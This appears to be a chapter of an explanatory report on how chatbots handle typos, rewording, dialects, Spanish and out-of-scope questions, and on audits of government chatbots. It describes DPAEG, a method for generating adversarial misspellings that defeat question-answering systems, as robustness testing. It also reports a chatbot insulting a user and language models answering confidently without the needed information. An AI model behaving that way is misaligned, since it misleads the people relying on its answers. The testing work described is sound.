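The typo experiment was much larger, but it didn't use any of the five service chatbots. Yuan and colleagues tested Apple's voice assistant Siri and Zo, a Microsoft chatbot built mainly for conversation, using three public sets of general-knowledge questions. WebQuestionsSP has 4,737 questions, CuratedTREC has 2,180 from evaluations of search technology held between 1999 and 2002, and WikiMovies-10k has 10,000 about films.

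The researchers first asked the assistant the original questions and kept only those it answered correctly, since a typo can't spoil an answer that is already wrong. They then altered these questions by replacing one or more letters in a word at random, or by swapping a word for another with a similar spelling.

| Question set | Siri: correct at first | Siri: of those, correct after a typo | Zo: correct at first | Zo: of those, correct after a typo |
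|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestionsSP | 20.61% | 36.57% | 26.24% | 73.66% |
| CuratedTREC | 22.68% | 42.62% | 35.23% | 68.89% |
| WikiMovies-10k | 10.57% | 35.33% | 13.72% | 69.21% |

The percentages after a typo are higher than the original ones for both assistants, which can look as if typos helped. They are higher because they are shares of a much smaller group of questions. For Siri on WebQuestionsSP, and assuming one altered version of each question, the counts are:

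$$4{,}737\times 0.2061\approx 976 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 976\times 0.3657\approx 357$$

Siri answered about 976 questions correctly, but got about 619 of them wrong after small changes in spelling. By the same calculation, Zo gave about 1,243 correct answers at first and 916 after the typos.

Typos may not have caused all of these large losses. The researchers don't report asking the unchanged questions a second time as a control, and some chatbots vary their replies, as XXX5 did when it received the same insult twice. Because the researchers kept only questions that the chatbots had already answered correctly, random variation could only lower the score.

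If each assistant had got 10% of its questions wrong on a simple repeat, that would account for about 98 of the 619 questions Siri lost and about 124 of the 327 Zo lost, or more than a third of Zo's losses. Allowing for a moderate amount of random variation would therefore reduce Siri's result only slightly but Zo's considerably.

The researchers conclude that Zo was more robust than Siri. The gap is wide, but each assistant was tested with typos only on the questions it had answered correctly without them, so the questions differed. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both had answered correctly.

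Some of the "typos" changed the meaning of the question. "What is the density of gold?" became "What is the destiny of gold?", which is an odd but valid question. Siri replied that it hadn't found anything, and the researchers counted this as a failure because the expected answer was still 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre. A person might guess that the user meant "density", but an assistant that always guessed this way would sometimes answer the wrong question. In a follow-up, *DPAEG* (2020), Xue, Yuan and colleagues had people check that they could still understand questions altered by an automatic test generator.

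The scoring looks strict in another published example. One question asked which team the basketball player Allen Iverson was playing for in 2010, and the researchers changed "play" to "pray". Siri listed four teams he had played for, including the expected answer, the Philadelphia 76ers. The researchers present this as a wrong answer, and a list of four is a poor reply to a question about one team. But Siri had clearly interpreted the question as one about Iverson's teams.

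Their remaining example changed "died" to "diked" in a question about Ryan Dunn's death. Siri returned a web search, and Zo replied that it was having trouble reading the message. Zo's other two replies were nonsense, such as "The gold with the power". None of the replies the researchers quote in full would have misled the user, but they count the same as false answers in the study's accuracy score.

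The results are now mainly of historical interest. Microsoft withdrew Zo from its last platform in September 2019, shortly before the study appeared in print. Hall (2026) reports in *Apple unveils new Siri AI, dedicated app, and enhanced Apple Intelligence features* that Apple presented a new Siri in June 2026, along with a collaboration with Google's Gemini. Even in 2019, the results would not have shown how well a railway's own chatbot handled typos, because such a chatbot has a narrower subject and a fixed set of stored questions, which might make it easier or harder to recover from a misspelling.

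### The proposed remedies

Yuan and colleagues propose four remedies but don't report testing any of them.

They advise developers to interpret questions with explainable models, such as linear models and decision trees. A developer can trace a wrong answer through such a model and correct the cause, which is much harder in a deep neural network. But explainable models don't necessarily make fewer errors. The researchers also note that neural networks had recently improved slot filling, so an operator that followed the advice might have to accept more mistakes in exchange for understanding them.

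Rule-based filters use hand-written rules to look for sensitive words in both the question and the answer. The researchers admit that these filters work poorly. People play word games, a slight change to a word can defeat a rule, and the rules sometimes catch normal words. Such a filter would probably not have helped in Zigong either, because the insults there were proverbial, without swear words.

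Fuzzy matching compares the user's words with a dictionary of sensitive words and accepts near matches as well as exact ones. A filter that allows for one changed or added letter catches "sh1t", which exact matching would miss, but it also catches "shirt", a word that a clothes shop's customers would use. The researchers concede that this method is inefficient and can fail on variants, and they conclude that chatbots had no effective way to filter sensitive words.

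Spell checking is the most practical of the four. If the chatbot can't find an answer, it checks the question for typos, proposes a correction, and searches again once the user confirms it. A passenger who typed "Is trian G7097 runing again?" could accept the corrected question with one tap. Asking first is sensible because a spell checker may also "correct" a place name or a surname.

But this remedy would miss many of the errors in the researchers' experiment. A checker that looks only for unknown words would accept "destiny", "pray" and "diked" because they are all real words. It would also miss the error if a passenger typed G7079 instead of G7097. Because the check runs only when the search fails, it would not catch a typo that produces a high-confidence match with the wrong answer.

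None of the four remedies adds data about suspended trains, helps a chatbot remember an earlier message or makes it check search results before passing them on. The researchers acknowledge that no satisfactory solutions existed at the time and call for more work by academics and industry.

### Which weaknesses belong to the older design

Incomplete slots mostly affect the older design. A language model can find a train number in a sentence without a template, and if its input includes the conversation history, the passenger shouldn't have to type the number twice. Neither design can report a suspension that is missing from the railway's data.

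The threshold for matching stored questions is also specific to FAQ matching, as are some of the problems with misspellings. But a RAG chatbot selects documents by similarity too, and can select the wrong ones. Its developers must still choose whether it should abstain or answer when the material it finds is weak.

Offensive replies can occur in either design. XXX3 and XXX4 repeated words that the user had supplied, so a filter on the question could have stopped them. A language model can produce an insult that the user did not supply. In January 2026, Yuanbao, a general-purpose assistant that the Chinese company Tencent has built into WeChat, called a user's request for help with a faulty emoji feature "stupid" and told the user to "get lost", according to Capital FM's *AI chatbot insults user, calling request ‘stupid’ and saying ‘get lost’* (2026).

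EyeShenzhen (2026) reports that Tencent found from its log that the user had done nothing to trigger the reply and that no employee had written it. Tencent called the incident a rare malfunction. A filter on the user's messages would have had nothing to block, so only a check on the chatbot's output could have stopped the insult.

Using unchecked search results is the weakness that depends least on a chatbot's design. When an FAQ-matching chatbot falls back on the web, it may return a plainly off-topic passage, and the user can often see the mistake. If a RAG chatbot retrieves the same passage, the language model may rewrite it as a fluent answer in the operator's usual tone, so the user has less reason to doubt it.

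## What happens when a question is misspelled, reworded or outside the chatbot's knowledge?

### One misspelled word

Suppose a council's FAQ-matching chatbot has a stored question about renewing parking permits, with the keywords {renew, parking, permit}, and another about fishing permits, with the keywords {renew, fishing, permit}. A user types "renew parkng permit". Software that compares whole words treats "parkng" as a new word, no closer to "parking" than to "fishing". The user's question therefore shares two of its three keywords with each stored question, and the cosine similarity is the same for both:

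$$\text{sim}=\frac{2}{\sqrt{3\times 3}}=\frac{2}{3}\approx 0.67$$

The typo removed the only word that distinguished the two questions. With the right spelling, the parking question would have scored 1 and the fishing question 2/3.

At a matching threshold of 0.7, the chatbot refuses to answer. At 0.6, both stored questions pass with the same score, so no threshold can separate the right answer from the wrong one. The software then needs a tie-breaking rule, such as picking the question that comes first in the database, and the user may get the wrong answer, about fishing.

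Comparing pairs of letters would help with misspellings. "Parkng" has five pairs and "parking" has six, and they share four (*pa*, *ar*, *rk* and *ng*), which gives a similarity of $4/\sqrt{5\times 6}\approx 0.73$. "Fishing" shares only *ng* with "parkng" and scores 0.18. But "painted" and "printed" score 0.67 by the same measure, so a chatbot that tolerates typos will sometimes confuse correctly spelled words that have different meanings.

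### When to answer and when to abstain

Whether the chatbot should risk an answer depends on what a mistake would cost. Let a right answer be worth $b$ to the user, let a wrong one cost $c$, and let abstention be worth 0. If the answer is right with probability $p$, answering is better than abstaining when

$$pb-(1-p)c>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{c}{b+c}.$$

For a low-stakes question, such as whether the town library has a café, a wrong answer might do about as much harm as a right one does good, so $b=c=1$ and the chatbot should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. But someone who gets the wrong deadline for appealing against a refused permit may lose the right to appeal. If that harm is 49 times the benefit of a right answer, the chatbot should answer only when $p$ exceeds $49/50$, or 98%.

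Abstention is rarely worth exactly 0. If it is worth $a$, the required probability becomes $(a+c)/(b+c)$. During office hours, when the chatbot can pass the user to a helpful member of staff, abstention might be worth 0.6, which raises the required probability for the café question from 50% to 80%. At midnight, with nobody to take over, abstention might be worth −0.4, which lowers it to 30%. A single threshold for all subjects and hours is therefore a poor compromise.

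The rule requires the probability that an answer is right, which a similarity score doesn't measure. In the permit example, the two scores of 2/3 can't both be probabilities, since only one of the answers fits. An operator can estimate the probabilities by having staff mark a sample of past answers as right or wrong, then calculating the share that were right at each level of similarity. If the scores tie and nothing else distinguishes the two permits, each has at most an even chance of being right, so picking one is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good. Asking "Parking or fishing?" takes the user one tap and is usually the better choice.

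### Searching for the typos that do the most damage

Yuan and colleagues had altered words at random in their 2019 typo tests. The follow-up by Xue and colleagues picks its targets. Their method, DPAEG (dependency parse-based adversarial examples generation), works as follows:

1. A parser works out the grammar of the question. In "Who painted Olympia?", *painted* is the main verb, *who* is its subject and *Olympia* its object.
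2. An algorithm uses this structure to extract the keywords.
3. For each keyword, the program generates misspellings and real words with similar spellings.
4. It puts these into the question to produce a large number of altered versions.
5. The tester sends them to the chatbot and checks the answers.

The method needs no access to the chatbot's internals, so an outsider could use it on a commercial service. Xue and colleagues tried it on Google Assistant and on DrQA, a research system that looks for answers in Wikipedia. The survey by Yigit and Amasyali lists the success rates, where success means that the altered question defeated the system:

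| Question set | DrQA | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| WebQuestionsSP | 83.73% | 52.47% |
| CuratedTREC | 78.49% | 45.34% |
| WikiMovies | 77.26% | 46.33% |

These rates overstate the trouble ordinary users would have, because DPAEG targets the words that matter most, while people's mistakes can fall on any word. As in the 2019 tests, some altered questions, such as "Who printed Olympia?", also have a new meaning. When people of different ages and native languages checked the altered questions, they understood most but not all of them.

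The researchers also checked DrQA's list of top candidate answers, not just its first answer. The list contained fewer correct answers, and ranked them lower, when the questions were altered. This matters for chatbots that offer users several stored answers, and for RAG chatbots, whose language model receives only the top few documents.

Other researchers attacked question-answering models by rewording questions. One team paraphrased questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, sometimes using words that appeared near a wrong answer. According to Yigit and Amasyali, the share of exactly correct answers from BERT, a widely used language model of the time, fell from 82% to 57%. In 2021, another team rephrased school arithmetic problems or moved the question to the front ("How many books do they have together given that Tim has 5 books…"), and one solver's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 32.3%. These results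 are dated because the models were far weaker than today's and most only picked answers out of a text they had been given.

### Misspellings in a RAG chatbot

A misspelled question can cause a RAG chatbot's software to fetch the wrong documents or its language model to misread the question. To test these effects separately, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *QE-RAG*, added typing slips, errors from misread handwriting and ordinary spelling mistakes to questions from six public datasets. They then gave two language models either the misspelled or the correct question, together with documents that the software had found using either version.

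The models did worst when they were given the damaged question and documents retrieved with it. Repairing either the question or the documents improved the answers, and repairing both worked best. Even if the language model can understand a misspelling such as "parkng", the search engine still has to fetch the right page.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a search model on questions containing errors, to find the documents for the correct version of each question. They used the documents it found to help a language model correct the spelling. Both steps made the answers more robust. The correction step needs the documents because language models tend to change words that were already right and may not recognise uncommon names.

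In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) tested four search methods with three small language models. They added typos to 10% or 25% of a question's words by replacing letters with neighbours on the keyboard, as in "when does the cannes film festival takr place". The typos made the language models much less accurate when they had no documents to consult. The models mostly recovered when given the correct documents, especially at the lower typo rate.

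Search by meaning copes well with rewording but was more sensitive to typos than keyword search. This may be because keyword search can ignore a typo such as "takr" and match the remaining words, whereas in search by meaning a typo can shift the single vector that represents the whole question. Keyword search has less of an advantage when the question contains few other useful words, as in "renew parkng permit".

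Some newer systems use adaptive RAG, in which the language model decides whether it needs to look anything up. This saves time and money on easy questions. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, found that this decision depends heavily on wording. They asked 12 people to reword 600 questions, twice each, without changing the meaning. In the worst case, at least one of the two rewordings reversed the model's decision for 55% of the questions.

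Of the six machine-made changes, misspellings lowered accuracy the most. On one set of questions that require several facts, they cut a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 63.4% to 50.6%. Some of the misspelled questions were much worse than typical typing ("Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme…"), so a careful typist would see a smaller drop. But the short, natural rewordings written by people sometimes lowered accuracy as much as misspellings did.

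The researchers traced one such failure. The question was which of two films had the director who was born earlier, and one film was *Harvest: 3,000 Years*. For both the original question and a clumsy human rewording, the model's first two searches were almost identical and found useful pages. But by the fourth search for the reworded question, the model was looking for "harvest 3000 years korean movie director", although the film is Ethiopian, and it found nothing useful. An early mistake like this is hard to correct because each search builds on the previous ones.

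Larger models were more accurate in these tests, but their stability did not improve as much. Both models are well behind the best current models, where the losses would probably differ in size. An operator can avoid the unstable decision about whether to search by having the software search the official documents for every question, though some of those searches will be unnecessary.

### The same request in other words

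Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, used a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They studied email assistants, but their first test closely resembles a RAG chatbot because software fetches five emails from an archive and the model answers a question from them. They had a language model rewrite 400 questions in different styles and used automatic checks to discard versions that changed what was being asked. Two of the researchers checked 120 of the rewritten requests and agreed in every case on whether the intent was the same.

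The model answered 92.8% of the original questions correctly. Accuracy was one percentage point lower for both the casual and formal versions, which could be chance, and 3.2 points lower for indirect requests. People often make indirect requests that a clerk would understand, such as "I'm not sure my permit will last until we move" instead of "When does my permit expire?"

Long-winded requests lowered scores by 3.0 points with a modern search method. With BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, they lowered scores by 26 points because the extra words pulled in the wrong emails. When BM25 had found the right email from the original wording, it still did so for 95.7% of the requests with the least padding but only 44.6% of those with the most. A customer who explains the whole story before asking for a refund might get a worse answer than one who types four words. Replacing BM25 with the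 modern method prevents most of the drop without changing the language model.

Indirect requests are harder to fix. The search usually still found the right email, but the model then misread what the user wanted. The losses were much larger when the assistant had to use tools to carry out a task. In a test with tools such as calendars and email, 52.7% of conversations were fully successful with the original wording. Indirect wording lowered that share by 22.4 percentage points, and formal wording by 13.9. In a second test with tools, accuracy started at 90.7% and fell by 10.7 points with indirect wording and 12.2 with formal wording.

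The assistants mainly left out actions they should have taken, and the rate of wrong actions didn't rise significantly. In customer service, omissions are less dangerous than wrong actions, but they are easy to miss. For example, a customer who asks politely and at length for a cancellation may get a courteous reply but still be charged because the chatbot never cancelled the service.

Chen and colleagues made 42 comparisons without adjusting for their number, so about two would look significant by chance. The result for indirect requests is reliable because it held in all three tests, with strong evidence in each. A result that appeared in only one test, such as the loss from emotional wording, is less reliable.

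### Dialects

Chen and colleagues also converted their questions into Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and Black South African English. In the email-archive test, these versions lowered scores by 2.6 to 3.9 points. The drop is modest, but speakers of these varieties face it every time they use the service, whereas anyone can make a typo.

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which features of a dialect make language models answer less accurately. They rewrote thousands of multiple-choice questions in six varieties of English and gave them to three smaller models. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o mini scored 87.7% in standard American English and 84.6% in Singaporean English.

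Three constructions were especially harmful: *it* in place of *there* ("it's a form for that"), a missing form of *be* ("she my landlord") and *y'all*. On questions where one of them applied, that construction alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss, and for between 64% and 85% in three American dialects. Testers could therefore check a chatbot with a handful of constructions instead of whole dialects.

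Pan and colleagues emphasise a larger loss, of up to about 20%, but this figure needs careful interpretation. Like Yuan and colleagues in 2019, they counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly in the standard version, so its score could only fall. For example, the smallest model, Gemma 2B, scored 34.1% on a broad test of knowledge in both standard and Singaporean English, but by Pan and colleagues' count it lost 21.6%. Guessing among the four options would give a score of 25%, so many of the model's correct answers were probably lucky. When the wording changed, it guessed correctly on different questions, and the gains cancelled out the losses.

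Both teams used software that applies documented grammar rules to standard English, which isn't how real speakers write. Chen and colleagues applied every rule wherever it fitted, which probably exaggerates the effect. But Pan and colleagues cite work in which texts written by speakers of African American English caused larger losses than the software's imitations.

The problem also occurs in languages other than English. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) found gaps between standard Vietnamese and regional dialects in all ten models tested, with central dialects causing the most trouble. Its question-answering test paired questions in dialect with source text in standard Vietnamese, as happens when a resident who writes in dialect questions a chatbot that relies on official guidance. A small gap can mean that a model does badly in both standard Vietnamese and dialect, according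 to the same study.

*DiaLLM* (2026) gives an example of Northern British English that a shop might receive: "Me parcel's not arrived; summat were up wi' the courier." According to the paper, a modern language model understands this message but answers in standard American English. For a parcel complaint, that hardly matters as long as the answer is right.

### English and Spanish

A change of language can matter more than a change of dialect. The best recent evidence is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study of US election information for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. For each of ten US states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions based on false or misleading claims. In June 2026, they asked six general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, every question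 in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 responses. None of the models was a chatbot that an election office offers to voters.

For the ordinary questions, seven analysts compared the responses with answers the team had compiled from official sources. Responses were accurate and complete 71% of the time in English but only 55% of the time in Spanish. The rate was 89% in English and 82% in Spanish for GPT-5.5, and 61% and 38% for Muse Spark. When asked whether people could vote by mail in a given state, the models gave a complete answer only 42% of the time in Spanish, 35 percentage points less than in English.

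Omissions caused most of the gap. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones or longer, but they more often left out a deadline, an exception or an accepted form of identification. Wrong or outdated answers were also more common in Spanish (18%) than in English (12%). Literal translation also blurred the difference between polling places and county election offices.

This may be partly because models sometimes don't search the web. Only about a third of responses that cited no source were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. De la Fuente and colleagues think the model probably skipped the search in these cases, which would be the same weakness Jang and colleagues found in adaptive RAG. An operator's chatbot that always consulted official pages would avoid this problem, but if those pages were only in English, it would still have to find and translate the right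 passage.

Answers were also more complete when users asked about a rule directly. Utah's mail ballots have a field for four digits of an identification number, but election officials can accept a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature check. When voters asked more broadly about voting by mail, as people who don't know about the rule would, only 9 of 36 responses mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the signature check.

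The gap between English and Spanish almost vanished for the leading questions. The models rejected the false claims in 91% of English responses and 89% of Spanish ones, perhaps because journalists had already debunked many of those claims at length.

The researchers asked each question only once per model and language, so small differences between models mean little. They chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, which makes the questions harder than average. They reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the extra safeguards of consumer apps. These limitations don't easily explain why every model did worse in Spanish.

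The language gap already existed in 2024, when a team asked five models the same 25 election questions in English and Spanish (Proof News, *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*). Fortune (2024) reported that more than half of the Spanish responses contained incorrect information, compared with 43% of the English ones. The two studies scored answers differently, so comparing their figures can't show how much models have improved.

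### Questions outside the chatbot's scope

A correctly spelled question may still have no answer in the chatbot's database or documents. Recognising such questions is called out-of-scope detection. The 2019 benchmark CLINC150 made it easier to measure. It contains requests on 150 subjects in ten areas, such as banking and travel, and others that fit none of those subjects. The early classifiers tested on it sorted the in-scope requests well but failed to recognise many of the out-of-scope ones.

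One reason is the way a classifier turns its raw scores into probabilities. For subjects with scores $z_1,\dots,z_n$, the usual formula is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_n}}$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, even if no subject fits the question. Suppose a council's chatbot covers parking, fishing and building permits, and somebody asks about parking a boat at the harbour. If the raw scores for the three subjects are 2, 0 and 0, the classifier gives parking permits a probability of $e^2/(e^2+2)\approx 79\%$, which means only that parking permits fit the question better than the other two.

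To handle questions outside the chatbot's knowledge, developers can raise the minimum probability required for an answer, or train the classifier on an extra category of irrelevant questions, though no set of examples can cover everything people might ask. They can also reject any question whose vector is far from those of all known questions. If the chatbot uses a language model, they can describe the service's scope in the system prompt or have a second model check whether the retrieved text contains an answer.

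Every method of detecting out-of-scope questions misses some and rejects some valid questions. If 100 of 1,000 questions are out of scope, a detector that catches 90% of them but also rejects 5% of the valid ones would let 10 unanswerable questions through and turn away 45 that the chatbot could have answered. A third of its 135 refusals would be wrong, even though the detector sounds accurate.

A chatbot can detect a question on an unrelated subject, such as football results, much more easily than one its guidance almost answers. For example, the guidance may explain how to renew a parking permit but not cover someone who has just moved to another district. That person's question shares all its important words with the guidance, so both keyword search and search by meaning will find a close match. Unless developers set a minimum score, a search for the top five documents returns five documents,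 however poorly they match the question.

Question-answering models have long given answers when they shouldn't. Yigit and Amasyali describe an older technique called input reduction, which deletes the least important words from a question one at a time. The model often kept its original answer even when the remaining words no longer formed an answerable question and a person would have asked what they meant.

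### Details that are missing or get lost

Some questions are within the chatbot's scope but incomplete. For example, the answer to "How much does a permit cost?" depends on which permit the user wants and perhaps where they live. A chatbot with slots for required details can ask for the missing one. A language model may also ask, or it may assume the most common case and give the price of a resident's parking permit to someone who wants a fishing permit.

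Follow-up questions depend on earlier messages for their meaning. A user might ask how to renew a fishing permit, then "What if it's already expired?" and then "And for parking?" A search for "And for parking?" alone would return general pages about parking. Many chatbots therefore have a language model rewrite the latest message as a complete question before the search. Here the rewrite must replace fishing with parking and either keep or drop the detail that the permit has expired. If the rewrite is wrong, the chatbot can answer the wrong question even when the search and the answer are otherwise correct.

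Long conversations add more chances for this, but most of the experiments above leave them out. De la Fuente and colleagues sent single questions with no history, as did Jang and colleagues, who list follow-ups among the things they didn't test. Chen and colleagues did use 50 conversations, with 194 user messages in total, in their first test with tools. But the test software restored the correct history before each of the assistant's turns, so one mistake couldn't lead to another. That can happen in real use, so the losses they measured may be too low.

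In the email-archive test, rewording broke 1.9% of previously correct answers when the question depended on earlier emails in a thread, only slightly more than the 1.6% for simple questions. It broke about 4% when users asked two things at once or when the answer required several steps of reasoning. However, reading an old thread is easier than keeping track of a live conversation, because the thread doesn't contain the assistant's own mistakes.

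### A fluent guess in place of a visible failure

Language models have largely fixed the failure in the permit example. A model that has been given the parking page will rarely misunderstand "parkng". In Chen and colleagues' email-archive test, scores fell by 1.8 points when the grammar was deliberately broken, a drop small enough to be chance. In 2019, random typos reduced Siri's correct answers by nearly two-thirds. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the improvement is clearly large.

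Chatbots have become worse at handling questions they don't have the answer to. When the search failed to find the necessary email, the model in Chen and colleagues' study gave a confident answer far more often than it reported that the information was missing. The researchers had instructed it to use only the emails, so an instruction in the prompt isn't enough to ensure that a chatbot won't answer when it lacks the information.

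In the election study, too, refusals appear to have been rare, because practically all the English answers were classed as complete, incomplete, outdated or wrong. De la Fuente and colleagues describe a pattern of false certainty, in which models gave definite answers about rules that had recently changed or that depended on circumstances. For example, all but one of the models gave Arizona voters an outdated deadline for fixing a signature problem.

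Under the answer-or-abstain rule, this policy of always answering makes sense only while the harm of a wrong answer, relative to the value of a right one, stays below $p/(1-p)$. If incomplete answers count as right, $p$ was 88% in English, so the harm of a wrong answer could be up to about seven times the value of a right one. In Spanish, $p$ was 82% and the limit falls to about 4.6 times. The harm to somebody who loses a vote because of a wrong deadline is probably above both limits. These limits use average accuracy, so they don't reflect that a model able to tell its weak answers from its strong ones would do better by abstaining on the weak ones.

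Operators also get no warning when a language model guesses fluently. An FAQ-matching chatbot can log any question that has no match above its threshold, and staff can then add a misspelling such as "parkng" as a variant or write a new answer. A language model's guess appears in the log as a plausible reply, so finding the error takes someone who knows the rules and has time to read the log.

The user also loses a warning that the chatbot found the wrong page, because a language model given the fishing page might write a polished answer about renewing a parking permit that includes the fishing fee.

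## How often do government chatbots give wrong answers?

Government chatbots built on language models answered between about 90% and 97% of questions accurately in their operators' latest tests. Auditors have reported much worse results for older chatbots, but their tests were too small to produce a reliable error rate, or had a different purpose. None of these figures independently measures how often a chatbot now in service gives the public wrong answers.

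### Six questions for Charlie

The Canada Revenue Agency, the country's tax authority, introduced a chatbot called Charlie in February 2020. Charlie was an older kind of chatbot that answered from prewritten scripts (CFJC Today, 2025). In October 2025, the Auditor General, who examines the government's work for Parliament, published a test of Charlie in *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2025).

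The auditors asked six questions, two each about individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two of the six accurately, while publicly available AI tools answered five. The audit report doesn't list the questions, name the other tools, or specify whether Charlie's four failures were false statements or just unhelpful replies.

Nardi (2025) wrote in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* that Charlie had given the auditors the wrong answer 66% of the time, and quoted an opposition politician who called a score of 33% unsatisfactory. The auditors asked only six questions, far too few to support such precise percentages.

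Suppose Charlie would answer a share $p$ of all such questions correctly, and the six were a random selection of them. The probability of exactly $k$ right answers is then

$$P(k)=\binom{6}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{6-k}.$$

A 95% confidence interval contains the values of $p$ that are reasonably compatible with the result. For two right answers out of six, it runs from about 4% to 78%. At the lower end, Charlie would get two or more questions right only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end, it would get two or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. For five right answers out of six, the interval runs from about 36% to nearly 100%.

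The two intervals overlap a great deal, so Charlie may have been no worse than the public tools. A question-by-question comparison leads to the same conclusion. Even if the public tools also correctly answered both questions that Charlie got right, the results differed on only three questions, all in the tools' favour. If neither side were better, each of those three would be equally likely to favour either side, and all three would favour the same side one time in four.

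A larger test would have given a much more precise estimate. With 20 right answers out of 60, the interval would run from 22% to 47%, and with 200 out of 600, it would run from 30% to 37%.

A chatbot that answered 90% of questions like these correctly would get four or more of the six wrong only about once in 800 tests. The auditors therefore had good grounds to say that Charlie had a problem, but six questions were too few to show how large it was.

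The interval also covers only random sampling error and assumes that the questions were a fair sample. Auditor General Karen Hogan told members of parliament that Charlie struggled with business questions because it held only general information about personal income tax, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts*. Two of the six questions were about business taxes. Charlie might have scored higher if all six had been about personal tax, or lower if all six had been about business taxes.

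A wrong answer is still a failure when Charlie, the tax agency's chatbot, lacks the relevant information, because a business owner who asks it a question can't know what it covers. But the remedy depends on the cause. A chatbot that lacks information needs more content, or at least a clear statement of what it covers, whereas one that matches questions to the wrong answers needs better matching.

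### What inspectors found at the US tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has had a chatbot for people with unpaid taxes or missing tax returns since December 2021. It gives preprogrammed responses and doesn't use a language model. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, tested the chatbot in March 2025 and published the results in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026).

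The inspectors tested both ways of using the chatbot, clicking through menus and typing into a search box. They followed 206 routes through the menus, from the opening options to the closing survey, and found 29 responses (14%) that the IRS could improve. Some contained broken links, and another offered a tax form to download but no instructions for completing it.

The search box did much worse. The inspectors typed 53 terms, and for 44 of them (83%) the chatbot either failed to recognise the term or gave an insufficient response. When they typed "Debit Card" or "Tax Pro Account", it repeated its opening menu, and for some terms it displayed computer code. The Spanish version had no search box, so its users had only the menus.

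TIGTA's examples are of missing or unhelpful information, not false statements about tax, so neither percentage is a rate of wrong answers. TIGTA also doesn't say how it chose the 53 terms or how often taxpayers type each one. If the nine terms that worked made up 60% of searches, the search box would fail on 40% of searches instead of 83%.

The inspectors also found that the IRS had never assessed the accuracy or effectiveness of its chat services. Officials had credited chatbots with reducing demand on the telephone lines, but the IRS could not substantiate this claim. At the end of a session, the chatbot asked whether its information had been helpful and thanked users with the words "We are collecting the information to help improve our service." IRS officials told the inspectors that they neither collected nor reviewed the responses.

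Much of TIGTA's report concerns live chat, a separate service in which employees type the replies. The report found that more than half of live chats went unresolved in 2023 and 2024, but this finding does not measure the chatbot's accuracy. It also comes from unreliable records, some of which show one employee handling 603 chats at once.

The IRS says it has since corrected the broken links and insufficient responses, and has asked its supplier to add a search box in Spanish. Faults like these are relatively easy to fix in the older design, because each response is a piece of text that staff can find and rewrite.

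### The new Charlie

The Canada Revenue Agency had already begun to replace Charlie's scripts with a language model. The test version answered over 1.5 million questions between April and August 2025, according to *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), the agency's briefing for a parliamentary hearing. The agency planned to expand the chatbot's sources that autumn from 6,000 web pages to over 18,000, which would fill some of the gaps that had weakened the old Charlie.

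Nardi reports that the agency told Parliament that tests before the release suggested an accuracy of "approximately 90%". For the older version, the agency gave 70% for one period, which is within the wide interval from the auditors' six questions. The agency's figures suggest an improvement, but Nardi does not report how many questions the tests used or what counted as a correct answer.

Even a 10% error rate matters at this scale. Applied to 1.5 million questions, it would mean 150,000 wrong answers in five months.

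Asked how many questions the new version had answered correctly in actual use, the agency replied that it could not determine the exact number without reviewing every transcript. That is true of the exact number, but nobody needs it. If specialists checked 400 answers chosen at random and found 90% of them right, the margin of error would be

$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{400}}\approx 0.03,$$

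or about 3 percentage points either way. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on whether the chatbot has answered 100,000 questions or 18 million. Checking 400 answers is perhaps a few weeks' work for one tax specialist, a small expense for a chatbot that has cost over C$18 million since 2018.

### AI Answers, a chatbot for the whole Canadian government

Another part of the Canadian government, the Canada.ca Experience Office (2025), did similar checks when it ran three public trials of AI Answers. This chatbot searches government websites and uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write short replies. Staff from the office and the departments concerned scored some of the answers.

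| Trial | Questions asked | Answers scored | Accuracy | Positive feedback from users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | 1,763 | 800, or about 230 | 94% | 88% |
| October–November 2025 | 2,866 | 994 | 95% | 77% |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 3,222 | 1,155 | 96.7% | 65% |

The office gives two incompatible figures for the number of questions scored in the first trial, 800 and 13% of the total (about 230). With either figure, the rise from 94% to 95% could easily be chance, and the rise to 96.7% is borderline. The trials also differed in method. Users reached the first through an invitation on a sign-in page, and the third through banners on pages about subjects such as employment insurance, public service pensions and measles. Software scored 174 of the answers in the third trial by comparing them with similar answers to similar questions.

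The improvement is clearer on a stricter measure, the share of answers the office calls "golden", meaning fully correct and useful. That share rose from 66% in the first trial to 80.5% in the second. About one in seven answers in the second trial counted as accurate but fell short in some way. In the third trial, evaluators most often complained that a link led to a general page about the topic instead of the page the user needed.

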